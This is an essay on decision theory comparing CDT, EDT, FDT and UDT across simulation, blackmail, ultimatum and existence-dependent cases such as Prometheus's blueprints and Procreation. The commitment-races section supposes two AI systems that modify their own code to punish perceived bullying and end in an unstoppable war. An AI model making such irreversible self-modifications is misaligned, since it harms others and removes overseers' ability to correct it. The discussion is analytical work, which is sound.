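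An ADT hitchhiker accepts the linking that she and her simulation act alike. The original is $999,000 better off if they both pay than if they both refuse, so she pays without having to decide how likely she is to be the simulation. Two identical players in a prisoner's dilemma accept a similar linking and cooperate, even if each wants money only for herself. ADT thus handles the case that Carlsmith uses against CDT. But Armstrong calls ADT the anthropic version of UDT and FDT, and a causal theorist will object to accepting a linking as a premise, since her choice does not cause the other agent's. Armstrong anticipates this objection and answers that any agent would want others, including her own future copies, to reason this way. A causal theorist therefore has a reason to recommend linkings to everyone else, but she still needs a reason to use one herself.

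### Can the right credences rescue CDT?

Cooper and colleagues leave CDT unchanged and ask whether suitable credences could always make it agree with the policy that is best in advance. In their setting, a policy is a probability for each action, such as cooperating 88% of the time, and the agent cannot tell one situation from another. Each choice in the problem belongs to a *dependant*, which may be a copy of the agent, a similar person or a prediction. A *dependence function* F maps the agent's policy to the dependant's behaviour. An exact copy cooperates with the same probability *p* as the agent, so F(*p*) = *p*.

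They call a policy *ratifiable* if an agent who expects to follow it cannot do better, by CDT's lights, by acting differently on this one occasion. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that if every dependant is an exact copy, the best policy in advance is always ratifiable with thirder credences. Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, proved a closely related result for UDT. (SIA, the "self-indication assumption", is another name for the thirder's rule.)

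Cooper and colleagues extend the result to dependants that are not exact copies. In their main example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

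F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

Theodora behaves exactly as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations and one original, and have credence 6/7 that she is a simulation. An exact model like this exists when F is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients.

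For other functions, Cooper and colleagues offer *generalised generalised thirding*. The agent's credence in being at a given choice is proportional to how often she expects that choice to come up, multiplied by a weight for the dependant who makes it. She also assumes that her act would have a certain effect if she were that dependant. The weight and the effect together must match how the dependant's behaviour responds to a small change in the agent's policy. They prove that if all the dependence functions are differentiable, the best policy in advance is ratifiable with these credences. The result doesn't require a simulation, so it covers a driver who only reads faces.

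By this stage, the credences have little to do with what the agent believes about where she is. A hitchhiker, for example, knows that she is not the driver's impression of her face. The method also allows many sets of credences for the same problem. With the 75% predictor, the agent may give 1/3 to being a simulation that fully determines whether box B is full. She may instead give 1/2 to being a prediction that raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%, and reach the same decision. The theorem shows that CDT's calculations can be made to support the best policy, but it gives the agent no independent reason to think she might be a prediction.

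Some of the assumptions that Carlsmith attacks are also built into the setting. All the dependants' choices serve the agent's own utility function, so when Dorothea imagines that she is one of Theodora's simulations, she still cares only about Dorothea. A dependence function records how the dependant's behaviour varies with the agent's policy, but not why. A predictor who reads the agent's genes may therefore have the same dependence function as one who simulates her, although an FDT agent would distinguish between them. Cooper and colleagues say they are trying to match EDT's standard, applied in advance.

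They also prove that for some problems in which the dependence function jumps, no reasonable set of credences makes the best policy ratifiable. The function jumps, for example, when a predictor rewards an agent who is certain to one-box but gives nothing to one who has any chance of taking both boxes. The theorem does not apply to such problems. "Reasonable" here means that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, believes that her act affects what that copy does, and gives no credence to being in a situation that never arises. The positive results also require the dependants to randomize independently each time they choose, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption can't be dropped.

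### More than one stable answer

Even where the theorem guarantees that the best policy is ratifiable, worse policies may be ratifiable too. Dorothea has three ratifiable policies. Cooperating about 88% of the time is the best policy available and earns her 2.19 on average. Always defecting earns 2.08, and cooperating about 36% of the time earns 1.68, the worst result any policy could give her.

A comment on *CDT EDT UDT* gives a simpler example. A forgetful driver passes two exits that she can't tell apart. She gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both. She should keep driving. But if she expects to leave at every exit, she is sure that she is at the first one and that if she drove on, she would leave at the second and get 0, so she leaves.

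Schwarz's blackmail victim can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the blackmailer simulates her receiving the letter and writes to her only if the simulation pays the $1. If she expects to pay, both the simulation and the original see a letter, so she gives each a credence of 1/2. Refusing would save the original $1 if the victim is the simulation but ruin her if she is the original, so she pays. If she expects to refuse, she is almost certain that she is the simulation, because the original hardly ever gets a letter. If the simulation paid, the original would get a letter, refuse to pay and be ruined, so the victim refuses.

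The same is true in Bomb if the simulated agent also sees a bomb. An agent has good reason to take whichever box she expects to take, Left or Right. The hitchhiker, however, has good reason to pay even if she expects to refuse, because a simulation that pays gets the original rescued even if the original then refuses. In blackmail, an agent who expects to pay risks ruin by refusing just this once, since she may be the original. If she follows CDT, she keeps paying however accurate the blackmailer is, whereas if she follows UDT, she refuses if he is accurate enough.

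## What changes when a chooser selects the agent for what it will do?

Newcomb's predictor fills the box for one-boxers and leaves it empty for two-boxers, but she has no stated motive. A blackmailer has a reason to write only to people who will pay, since she wants the money and may lose something if her victim refuses. She is a *chooser*, a selector who is an agent and selects because she cares what the output will be. She and her victim are therefore playing a game, and each can gain by anticipating the other.

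### What refusing costs the agent

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent, and she has written a program that would publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, she can't stop it, and it stops only if the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She runs it if and only if she predicts that the agent would pay.

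If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, a policy of paying costs the agent $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. Refusing then costs $900 on average, which is less than $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses even when the program is already running. They say the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110. They presumably meant 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100.

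Suppose the blackmailer is right about payers and refusers equally often, with probability *q*. She demands *d* and threatens damage *D*. By the selection formula, paying costs *q* × *d* on average and refusing costs (1 − *q*) × *D*, so refusing is the better policy when

*q* / (1 − *q*) > *D* / *d*

If the demand is $1,000 and the damage is $1,000,000, refusing is better only when the odds of a correct prediction exceed 1,000 to 1, so *q* must be above about 0.999. At 99% accuracy, refusing costs $10,000 on average and paying costs $990, so an FDT agent pays.

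In Parfit's hitchhiker, reaching the city is worth almost as much to a hitchhiker who pays ($999,000) as to one who doesn't ($1,000,000). Paying is therefore the better policy even if it makes rescue only slightly more likely, so the driver's predictions need to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. In Mechanical Blackmail, a refuser who gets a threat loses a thousand times as much as a payer who gets one, so refusing is the better policy only if refusers get threats less than a thousandth as often as payers do.

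Staying out of a bad choice does not always take a more accurate predictor than getting into a good one. The ultimatum game is a counterexample. One player proposes how to split $100, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the proposer offers $1 to anyone he expects to accept it and $40 to anyone he expects to reject it. The responder wants to avoid being offered $1. Compared with getting $40, she is $39 worse off if she accepts the $1 and $40 worse off if she rejects it. Because these losses are nearly equal, rejecting $1 offers is the better policy even if the proposer is right only 51% of the time.

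Blackmail can have a low threshold when the demand is large. In a version by Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher demands $100 million from a share-trading program and threatens it with a computer virus that would cost the researcher and the program at least $150 million each. The table gives payoffs relative to never facing the choice.

| Case | Better policy if predictions are accurate enough | Payoff in the choice | Payoff of the alternative | Accuracy needed |
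|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay | +$999,000 | +$1,000,000 | 0.50025 |
| Ultimatum game | Reject $1 | −$40 | −$39 | 0.506 |
| The trading program | Refuse | −$150 million | −$100 million | 0.6 |
| Mechanical Blackmail | Refuse | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | 0.999 |

The same inequality gives the most that a blackmailer can get from an FDT agent, which falls as the blackmailer's accuracy rises. If the damage is $1,000,000 and the blackmailer is 99% accurate, the agent pays any demand below about $10,100. At 99.99% accuracy, she pays only if the demand is below about $100. A CDT agent who receives the threat pays anything up to $1,000,000, however accurate the blackmailer is.

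### What a refusal costs the blackmailer

Let *r* be the blackmailer's credence that the agent would pay if threatened. She gains *g* if the agent pays and loses *c* if the agent refuses. Making the threat is worth *r* × *g* − (1 − *r*) × *c* to her, and staying silent is worth nothing, so she makes it when

*r* > *c* / (*g* + *c*)

In Mechanical Blackmail, *g* is $1,000 and *c* is $1,000,000, so the blackmailer has to be more than 99.9% sure of being paid. The agent's threshold is the same number because both would lose the same amount from publication and the blackmailer gains what the agent pays. But the agent's threshold applies to how often the blackmailer predicts correctly, while the blackmailer's applies to the probability that this particular agent will pay, which also depends on how common payers are.

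Suppose half of all people would pay a blackmailer. If a 99% accurate blackmailer predicts that someone will pay, her credence that they will is 99%, which is too low for her to threaten anyone. If 99% of people would pay, the same prediction gives her a credence of 99.99%, and she makes the threat. Refusers therefore protect both one another and payers, because the more refusers there are, the more accurate a blackmailer has to be before any threat is worth making.

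The agent's policy affects the blackmailer's prediction, which changes how much she can expect to gain from a threat. This changes what she does only if her threshold lies between the credence she would have that the agent will pay after predicting "refuse" and the one she would have after predicting "pay". For example, if the ransomware gang demands $100 and loses $25 in wasted work and police attention when a company refuses, it attacks any company it thinks is more than 20% likely to pay. If half of companies pay and the gang's predictions are 99% accurate, a company it predicts will refuse has a 1% chance of paying, so the gang leaves that company alone.

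Now suppose the gang automates its attacks, so that a refusal costs it only 50 cents. Its threshold falls to about 0.5%, and it attacks everyone. Its predictions are as accurate as before, but refusing no longer deters it. A company in this position might do better to increase the gang's loss from a refusal, for example by reporting every attack to the police.

A chooser's attitude to risk also matters. A researcher who cared only about his average winnings would release the virus against the trading program if he was more than 60% sure of being paid. Soares and Fallenstein stipulate that the researcher is very risk-averse and releases it only when he is quite sure of being paid. This makes refusing to pay a better deterrent, since moderate doubt will stop him.

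### Threatening everyone

In all these cases, the agent's policy determines what the blackmailer does. She could instead threaten everyone, whatever she predicts. If her predictions are always correct when she makes them, the results are as follows.

| | The agent refuses | The agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| The blackmailer threatens only predicted payers | No threat, and nobody loses anything | The agent loses $1,000 and the blackmailer gains it |
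| The blackmailer threatens everyone | Each loses $1,000,000 | The agent loses $1,000 and the blackmailer gains it |

If the blackmailer threatens only predicted payers and the agent refuses, neither can do better by changing only her own policy. The same is true if the blackmailer threatens everyone and the agent pays. Each combination is therefore an *equilibrium*. The agent prefers the first and the blackmailer prefers the second, but the payoffs don't determine which one they will reach. FDT agents do well in Mechanical Blackmail because Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the blackmailer is selective.

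The blackmailer need not be indiscriminate. Suppose she threatens every predicted payer and also one in 500 predicted refusers, chosen at random. Refusing now costs the agent $2,000 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent who knows this pays. The blackmailer gains $1,000 from everyone who pays and loses an average of $2,000 for everyone who still refuses, so she can profit from deliberately threatening some predicted refusers if more than two thirds of people pay.

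Whether an FDT agent should give in to such a blackmailer depends on why the blackmailer adopted her policy. If she adopted it because she predicted that the agent would give in, an agent who would refuse even an indiscriminate blackmailer would have given her no reason to adopt it. If she would have adopted it anyway, refusing costs the agent $1,000,000 without preventing the blackmail. Both blackmailers send the same letter, so the agent may be unable to tell which one sent it.

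### Commitment races

The blackmailer and the agent each want to commit first, the blackmailer to threatening everyone and the agent to refusing. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who choose entirely by expected consequences can get caught in such a race. These agents do not care whether someone's past malice produced their options. They are therefore both "bullies", who threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and "cowards", who give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect.

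His simplest example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver can then only swerve or crash. But if both do this at the same moment, they crash. Two people dividing a pie face a similar problem. Whoever first commits to taking most of it leaves the other to choose between a small share and nothing.

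Which agent commits "first" here depends on what each knows about the other's commitments when she makes her own, and she need not be the one who commits earlier in time. A blackmailer who works out today that her victim will refuse tomorrow is responding to the refusal. The victim may also work out that the blackmailer will threaten everyone. Each would then prefer to decide without having worked out what the other will do, so that the other has to adapt to her.

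This is awkward for FDT and UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT agents' lack of need to bind themselves as an advantage, because these agents already act as they would have committed to act. Kokotajlo accepts that consequence-driven agents have a strong incentive to become updateless, but points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. An agent with limited time to think also has to decide how much to learn about game theory and other agents before becoming updateless. Thinking longer will help her understand what she is committing to, but others may commit before her.

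*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example of how this could go wrong between two AI systems. Each thinks briefly about bargaining, then modifies itself to severely punish anyone who bullies it. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds what the sender would get under the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are respectable mathematical definitions of a fair division, but they can give different shares. When the systems meet years later, each makes a demand it considers reasonable, and they end up in an all-out war that neither can call off.

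Kokotajlo argues that even agents clever enough to modify themselves may fail to foresee this and make sensible commitments, because the pressure to commit early applies before they are wise enough to choose well. Together they would gain by learning more first, but each gains by committing sooner. To the objection that people seldom carry out threats that would also hurt themselves, he replies that this is partly because of reputation and partly because people can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its code. He says he resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything. He describes his claims as weakly held, and is not certain that the problem is big.

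There is no generally accepted solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent can resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. A note added within days reports a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining, more modest claim is that if two sides have already made slightly conflicting commitments, the proposal would keep the conflict from becoming a disaster.

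Commitment races undermine the general claim that agents who choose policies are safe from extortion. If the blackmailer also chooses her policy by predicting how others will respond to it, the advice to choose the best policy applies to both her and the agent, and it does not determine which of them adapts to the other. Commitment races do not show that refusing Mechanical Blackmail is a mistake, because in that problem the blackmailer's policy is fixed and the agent knows it.

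### Rewarding the algorithm itself

A blackmailer who wants $1,000 has no reason to care which decision theory leads her victim to pay, but other selectors might care about the theory itself. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT. They also invent "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. This is usually a terrible theory, but its followers do well if a predictor rewards exactly those who follow it. An FDT agent can't earn these rewards by returning a different output, because the selector responds to the theory she follows rather than to her output.

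Yudkowsky and Soares exclude these problems as unfair, since their claim for FDT covers only problems where the outcome depends solely on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the prize doesn't depend on how or why an agent takes one box, so an agent who wants the million only has to take one box predictably.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they can't yet define precisely what makes a decision problem fair. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The punishment depends only on what the agent does, so the problem looks fair, but the FDT agent always loses and agents who follow other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think the right comparison is with how a CDT agent does when the copy follows CDT. However, they have no general way to convert a problem that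 is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem that is unfair to another.

*On Functional Decision Theory* takes the objection further by asking what it means for an outcome to "depend" on the agent's behaviour. If it means her behaviour is evidence about the outcome, then EDT agents will often do better than FDT agents in fair problems. If it means a different choice would have led to a different outcome, a causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the agent's payoff also depends on what is already in the box, which she cannot control. Schwarz accepts that there may be a sense of "depend" on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks this sense is tailored to FDT and that nobody has a neutral one.

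Schwarz also thinks Newcomb's Revenge, where the demon rewards two-boxers, is no more unfair than the original problem, because he considers the two completely analogous. The analogy is closest if both demons just follow a rule, and weaker if the chooser has a stake in what the agent does. A driver who wants her fare has a reason to prefer hitchhikers who will pay, and a blackmailer has a reason to avoid victims who won't. Someone who rewards two-boxers for how they would behave in a different game needs some other motive. This is a reason to expect such people to be rare, but it isn't the neutral definition of fairness that Schwarz asked for.

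### Passing the test

An agent can also exploit a chooser's mistakes. A hitchhiker who can tell a simulated arrival from a real one, like Carlsmith's agent who reads on the wall whether she is the simulation, can pay only in the simulation. FDT allows this because the two arrivals are different inputs, and her algorithm can return a different output for each. Similarly, a blackmail victim might refuse in every test but pay if a real threat arrives. As long as the blackmailer trusts the test, she rarely gets a threat, and when she does, she loses only $1,000.

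The trick stops working when the chooser finds out about it. Suppose the drive costs the driver $200 in petrol and time, so that she gains $800 if the hitchhiker pays and loses $200 otherwise. By the same rule as the blackmailer's, she should offer a lift only if she is more than 20% sure of being paid. If she knows that the hitchhiker can recognise a test, she learns nothing from a pass and has to rely on what she knows about such hitchhikers in general. If they hardly ever pay, she leaves them in the desert, including any who would have paid. A hitchhiker who can recognise tests would therefore do better to show the driver, if she can, how she will behave when she really arrives.

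### Pride instead of policy

A chooser who cares only about what an agent does will treat two agents alike if they behave alike, whatever their reasons. An agent can therefore get much of FDT's protection by other means, such as the pride that makes Schwarz's blackmail victim refuse even under CDT. With the sums from Mechanical Blackmail, the victim has to mind giving in as much as losing another $999,000.

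If Schwarz wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise. He credits the idea to others, and particularly recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*. Schwarz lists punishing people who make unfair offers among the things that real people care about, and someone who wants to do that has a reason to reject a $1 offer in the ultimatum game without thinking about policies. So the fact that people reject low offers, and often benefit from being known to do so, is not evidence that they reason as FDT agents do.

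Defenders of FDT object that this changes the problem instead of solving it, since the problem specifies what the agent wants. Schwarz can reply that an engineer can choose the agent's preferences as well as its decision theory. But the engineer would have to choose carefully, because preferences that help in one problem can do harm in another. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, each prisoner gets one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will try to minimise the total. If her twin stays silent, the total is two years if she does too and ten if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is ten years whatever she does. She therefore has a reason to stay silent and no reason to confess.

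The same concern for others makes her an easy target in Mechanical Blackmail. If she cares about the blackmailer's money as much as her own, paying only moves $1,000 between them, while refusing costs them $2,000,000 in total. So she pays, and the blackmailer can predict that she will. To be safe from blackmail, she needs pride or a taste for revenge, either of which could lead to a damaging fight with someone equally proud.

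Pride also protects the agent in some cases where FDT does not. An FDT agent pays a blackmailer who is only 99% accurate, or one who deliberately threatens a few refusers, because paying is then the cheaper policy. A proud agent still refuses, so a blackmailer who knows this gains nothing by threatening him. If she threatens him anyway, he loses the $1,000,000, which he minds less than giving in.

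## Can a choice affect whether the agent exists?

A blackmailer's victim exists whether or not a letter comes, and the hitchhiker exists before the driver looks at her. But some selectors determine whether the agent exists at all. An agent who identifies with her algorithm then has to ask whether its output affects whether she exists. These cases are harder for FDT than the earlier ones, because the agent is more certain that she exists than that a box is full or a letter is real.

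### Prometheus's blueprints

In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, HonoreDB (2011) has Omega offer the agent two boxes with $100 in each. She may take both or only box B, and nothing else follows from her choice. Omega then tells her that a god called Prometheus created her from one of a large set of blueprints for human embryos. For each blueprint, he guessed how the resulting person would respond to this offer. He created the people he expected to take only box B and filed the other blueprints away. His guesses were good but not perfect.

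Let *E* be what existing is worth to the agent in dollars, compared with never having existed, and let *p* be the probability that Prometheus guesses correctly about a blueprint. In the selection formula, *v* is now the payoff of never existing, which is zero. So

EU(one box) = *p* × (*E* + $100)

EU(both boxes) = (1 − *p*) × (*E* + $200)

If *p* is 0.6, taking one box is the better output when *E* is above $100. At exactly $100, each output is worth $120. An agent who values her existence at $1,000,000 should take one box whenever *p* is above about 0.500025, so Prometheus needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If she regrets existing so much that $100 would not make up for it, she should take both boxes, at least if Prometheus predicts better than chance.

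These figures assume that Prometheus worked out what the grown person would decide. If he had only looked for a gene correlated with taking one box, an FDT agent would treat the gene like the smoking lesion and take both boxes. If he had simulated her, she might be the simulation, and a CDT agent who wanted the original to exist could then take one box too.

Otherwise, CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, however much they value their lives. They know they exist and that taking the second box won't change this. HonoreDB expects anyone who would take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem to take both here too.

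In Newcomb's problem, a correctly predicted two-boxer leaves with less money than the one-boxers, but in Prometheus's problem she never exists. Aris Katsaris, commenting on HonoreDB's post, points out that everyone who takes one box exists and has $100, while everyone who takes both exists and has $200. Fewer two-boxers exist, but the argument that one-boxers end up with more money doesn't carry over to Prometheus's problem unless one counts people who never existed among the losers.

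### The value of having existed

HonoreDB thinks the universe is better for having HonoreDB in it, but grants that some people who would hate to stop existing wouldn't mind never having existed. Setting *E* at zero doesn't accurately describe such a person. With *E* at zero, she still counts $100 as a gain over never existing, and taking one box makes it more likely that she is there to receive it, so under the formula she should still take one box whenever *p* is above two thirds.

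Someone who puts no value on having come to exist still cares how her life goes if she has one, so she compares *E* + $100 with *E* + $200 and takes both boxes. She can do this while following FDT, because she accepts that her output bears on whether Prometheus created her but doesn't care whether he did.

Another commenter observes that total utilitarians would take one box and average utilitarians would take both. Suppose 1,000 blueprints would all grow into people with the agent's algorithm. If it returns "one box", about 1,000 × *p* of them come to exist, each with *E* + $100. If it returns "both boxes", about 1,000 × (1 − *p*) exist, each with *E* + $200. Their total welfare in each case is 1,000 times the corresponding expected utility above. The average among those who exist is always $100 higher with both boxes.

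An impartial agent might not value her own existence even if she cares about the total. One reader of the post reasons that if he weren't alive and happy, presumably someone else would be. Suppose Prometheus had room for a fixed number of people and replaced each rejected blueprint with another. Then *v* would be the value of the replacement's life rather than zero. If that life were as good as the agent's, her output's effect on whether Prometheus creates her would make almost no difference to the total, and she might as well take the extra $100.

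### When existing costs more than $100

An agent who takes one box in order to exist gives up little. Katsaris suggests a variant in which the agent must choose between mutilating herself horribly and receiving $1,000,000, and Prometheus created only people he expected to choose mutilation. If he is right 99.99% of the time and the agent values her life at $10,000,000, a policy of taking the money has an expected value of 0.0001 × $11,000,000, or $1,100. The policy of mutilation is therefore better unless she values avoiding the injury at more than about $9,998,900, nearly the full value she places on her life.

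Katsaris would take the money. If the blueprints contained equal numbers of each kind of person, about ten thousand people would choose mutilation for every one who took the million. But Katsaris already knows which kind of person he is, and how many others there are of each kind doesn't concern him. He adds that nobody can reward or punish someone who doesn't exist, so any bargain that relies on doing so is a trick.

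LessWrong users omnizoid and Heighn later argued over a similar case, in which a predictor creates only people he predicts will cut off their own legs. Everyone in the case prefers life without legs to not existing. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn accepts that an FDT agent would cut off her legs, and says her decision procedure makes the decision twice, once when she faces it and once "in the predictor's head", while he is considering whether to create her. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid answers that people make decisions only after they exist, and that by then there is no chance of their not existing.

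Soares thinks that his algorithm controls his past but that he himself does not. He compares himself to a long calculation that includes checking whether a number is divisible by 7. If someone had earlier based a bet on that check alone, it would be odd to say the whole calculation caused the bet. On this view, the person with legs had no say in her creation, though her algorithm did. She still needs a reason why what her algorithm did before she existed should lead her to give up her legs.

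The hitchhiker's earlier self might give her a reason to do as the driver expected. omnizoid notes that she can act before the driver decides, so she has a chance to try to be rational about being rescued. People whom Prometheus creates have no such chance. They had no past selves when he chose them, so the proposal to treat FDT's recommendations as loyalty to one's past self gives them no reason to do as he expected. UDT also becomes harder to interpret, because the agent held no beliefs before Prometheus chose her blueprint, and a theorist therefore has to supply the prior.

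A commenter on *You're in Newcomb's Box* defends setting aside one's own existence as evidence. Ordinary evidence can point either way. If receiving a letter is evidence of termites, not receiving it is evidence against them. But nobody can observe that she doesn't exist, so people who update on their existence all move in the same direction, and their updates can't balance out. However, the same is true of a patient who wakes up after a dangerous operation, because patients who died never learn that they died. Yet nobody would advise her to remain unsure whether she survived. The lack of balance is a reason for her to be careful about what else she infers from surviving, such as how safe the operation was.

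HonoreDB thinks some real parents are in Prometheus's position. They were justifiably confident that their child would turn out a certain way, and would not have had her otherwise. Some of their expectations would be repugnant, but if a person should take one box for Prometheus, the child of such parents seems to have some reason to fulfil even those. HonoreDB adds that the same reasoning suggests a way to make an AI want to carry out its creators' intentions.

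### A father who followed the same theory

In a case that Schwarz calls Procreation, an agent is deciding whether to have children. She knows that they would make her life miserable, but she would much rather exist miserably than not exist. She also has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. Her father did not predict anything, but if FDT recommended against having children, she might well not exist.

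Let *m* be the value of a miserable life with children and *h* the value of a happy life without them, with zero for not existing. Let *r* be the probability that she would not exist if her algorithm returned "do not procreate". If it returns "procreate", assume that she certainly exists. An FDT agent then procreates when

*m* > (1 − *r*) × *h*

Suppose *m* is 40 and *h* is 100. If *r* is 0.7, procreating is worth 40 and remaining childless is worth 30, so she procreates. If *r* is 0.5, remaining childless is worth 50, so she remains childless. The two options are equally good when *r* is 0.6. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells her to procreate, but this follows only if *r* is high enough for the values in question, and a "significant probability" of not existing may not be enough. *r* can't be higher than her credence that her father decided in this way, since a father who decided in some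 other way would have had or not had her for reasons of his own.

CDT and EDT agents who know they exist compare 100 with 40 and remain childless. Schwarz says FDT agents in this situation have much worse lives than CDT agents, and he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better.

Schwarz uses the case to show that FDT is not just advice about which dispositions to have. The agent's dispositions had no effect on her father, who never studied or tried to predict her. Even an updateless CDT agent would choose not to have children, because her policy did not cause his. Only the impossible supposition about the function itself connects the two decisions.

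The numbers also depend on her caring only about herself. Suppose she cares equally about her father, whose life is also worth 40 with children and 100 without. If their algorithm returns "procreate", she exists, but both live miserably, for a total of 80. If it returns "do not procreate" and *r* is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that he lives happily and she never exists (a total of 100) and a 30% chance that he has her anyway and she remains childless (140). The average is 112, so she should not procreate.

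Two commenters on Schwarz's post objected that the case is impossible. If the father faced exactly the same choice, he had children because he believed his own father had faced it, and so on back through the family. But some ancestor must have come first, and his existence did not depend on a father's use of FDT. He therefore had no reason to make himself miserable by having children, so his descendants would never have existed.

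Schwarz answered one of them by pointing out that he had said only that the agent has *reason to believe* her father faced the same choice. This is a good answer, because an algorithm's output depends on what the agent believes. The first ancestor may have had strong but misleading evidence about his own father. He would then have had children to secure his own existence, which was never at risk, and his descendants would have been right to believe that their fathers faced the same choice.

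### Procreation*

Heighn makes a different objection in *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* and *Defending Functional Decision Theory*. The father follows FDT whatever theory the agent follows, so the agent's existence depends on her choice only if she follows FDT too. With Heighn's figures, a childless life is worth $1,000,000, a life with children is worth $100,000, and the father's decision matches an FDT agent's with probability 0.99. The FDT agent's expected value is therefore $99,000 if she procreates and $10,000 if she remains childless. A CDT agent can take her existence for granted, remain childless and get the full $1,000,000. She ends up $901,000 ahead (Heighn's post gives $990,000), but Heighn thinks this shows only that the two agents faced different problems.

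Heighn therefore proposes *Procreation\**, in which the father followed the same decision procedure as the agent. FDT agents procreate and live miserably. CDT agents would choose not to procreate, but their fathers would have made the same choice, so CDT agents almost certainly don't exist. Heighn concludes that FDT does better.

The table compares the cases using values like Schwarz's, with *m* at 40 and *h* at 100. It assumes that the father certainly faced the choice and did what his theory recommends.

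| | Father follows FDT (Procreation) | Father follows CDT | Father follows the agent's theory (Procreation*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 40 | Never exists | 40 |
| CDT agent | 100 | Never exists | Never exists |

Heighn fills in the middle column differently. If the father follows CDT, Heighn says, an FDT agent can safely remain childless and be happy, while a CDT agent never exists because her father decided as she does. But this case doesn't favour either theory, because the father's decision doesn't depend on which theory his child would have followed. If CDT kept him childless, neither agent exists. If he had a child despite his theory, she can remain childless and be happy whichever theory she follows.

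Unlike Procreation, Procreation* gives every agent the same description of her problem. omnizoid was not persuaded by the complaint that Procreation is unfair, and said that FDT agents in it could do better by following CDT. Heighn replied that following CDT wasn't an option, since the agent was choosing whether to have children. But remaining childless was an option, and the FDT agent turned it down. The complaint of unfairness explains why she ends up worse off than a CDT agent, but a critic can still say that she chose badly.

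In Procreation*, families that follow FDT are more likely to continue than families that follow CDT. A causal theorist can agree with this, and it does not show that an agent who is already alive should procreate. If an FDT agent and a CDT agent both exist, the CDT agent has the better life in this case too.

### How many instances there are

A commenter on *Defending Functional Decision Theory* objected that the agent in Procreation* already exists. The commenter said she might reasonably be uncertain about how many branches of reality contain her, but not about whether this instance of her exists. Anyone claiming that FDT beats CDT would have to argue that she should care about the number of branches, and that is arguably a matter of preference.

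Heighn answered that if the agent exists and decides exactly as her father did, she will procreate, so she isn't a CDT agent. This inference may be correct, like that of the guest who sees liver on her plate, but it gives the agent no reason to procreate. Heighn partly recognises this, adding that if one takes the agent's existence as given, there isn't much of a decision left.

Heighn's more useful point is that the agent's output affects how many instances of her algorithm run. Her father runs it whatever it returns, and if it returns "procreate", he has a child who runs it again, which makes two instances rather than one. The hitchhiker's output similarly affects whether she reaches the city. But an extra instance isn't necessarily an extra copy of *her*. Her father runs the same algorithm without being her, so his survival would do little to satisfy her if she wanted to exist herself.

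Suppose there are 100 equally real branches in which her father faced the choice. If her algorithm returns "procreate", she exists in all of them with a life worth 40, for a total of 4,000. If it returns "do not procreate" and *r* is 0.7, she exists in 30 of them with a life worth 100, for a total of 3,000. An agent who cares about the number of branches and wants the largest total would therefore procreate, but one who wants her life to go well in whichever branches she exists would not, even if *r* were 0.99.

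Readers of HonoreDB's post had already disagreed about this. One suggested that if the agent took both boxes, she would still exist in this universe, but Prometheus would never have created her in most others. Another replied that she might then "exist less", but that he didn't care about existing less often.

The commenter on Heighn's post describes Procreation* as "mixed-upside" updatelessness. *Two Types of Updatelessness* uses that term for cases where the agent gives something up in some branches to gain in others, and contrasts them with "all-upside" cases, which require no such sacrifice. It suggests that a decision procedure could handle all-upside cases fairly objectively, while mixed-upside ones would need more compromise. In Procreation*, the agent gives up 60 in every branch where it would have existed anyway and gains a life worth 40 in each of the others.

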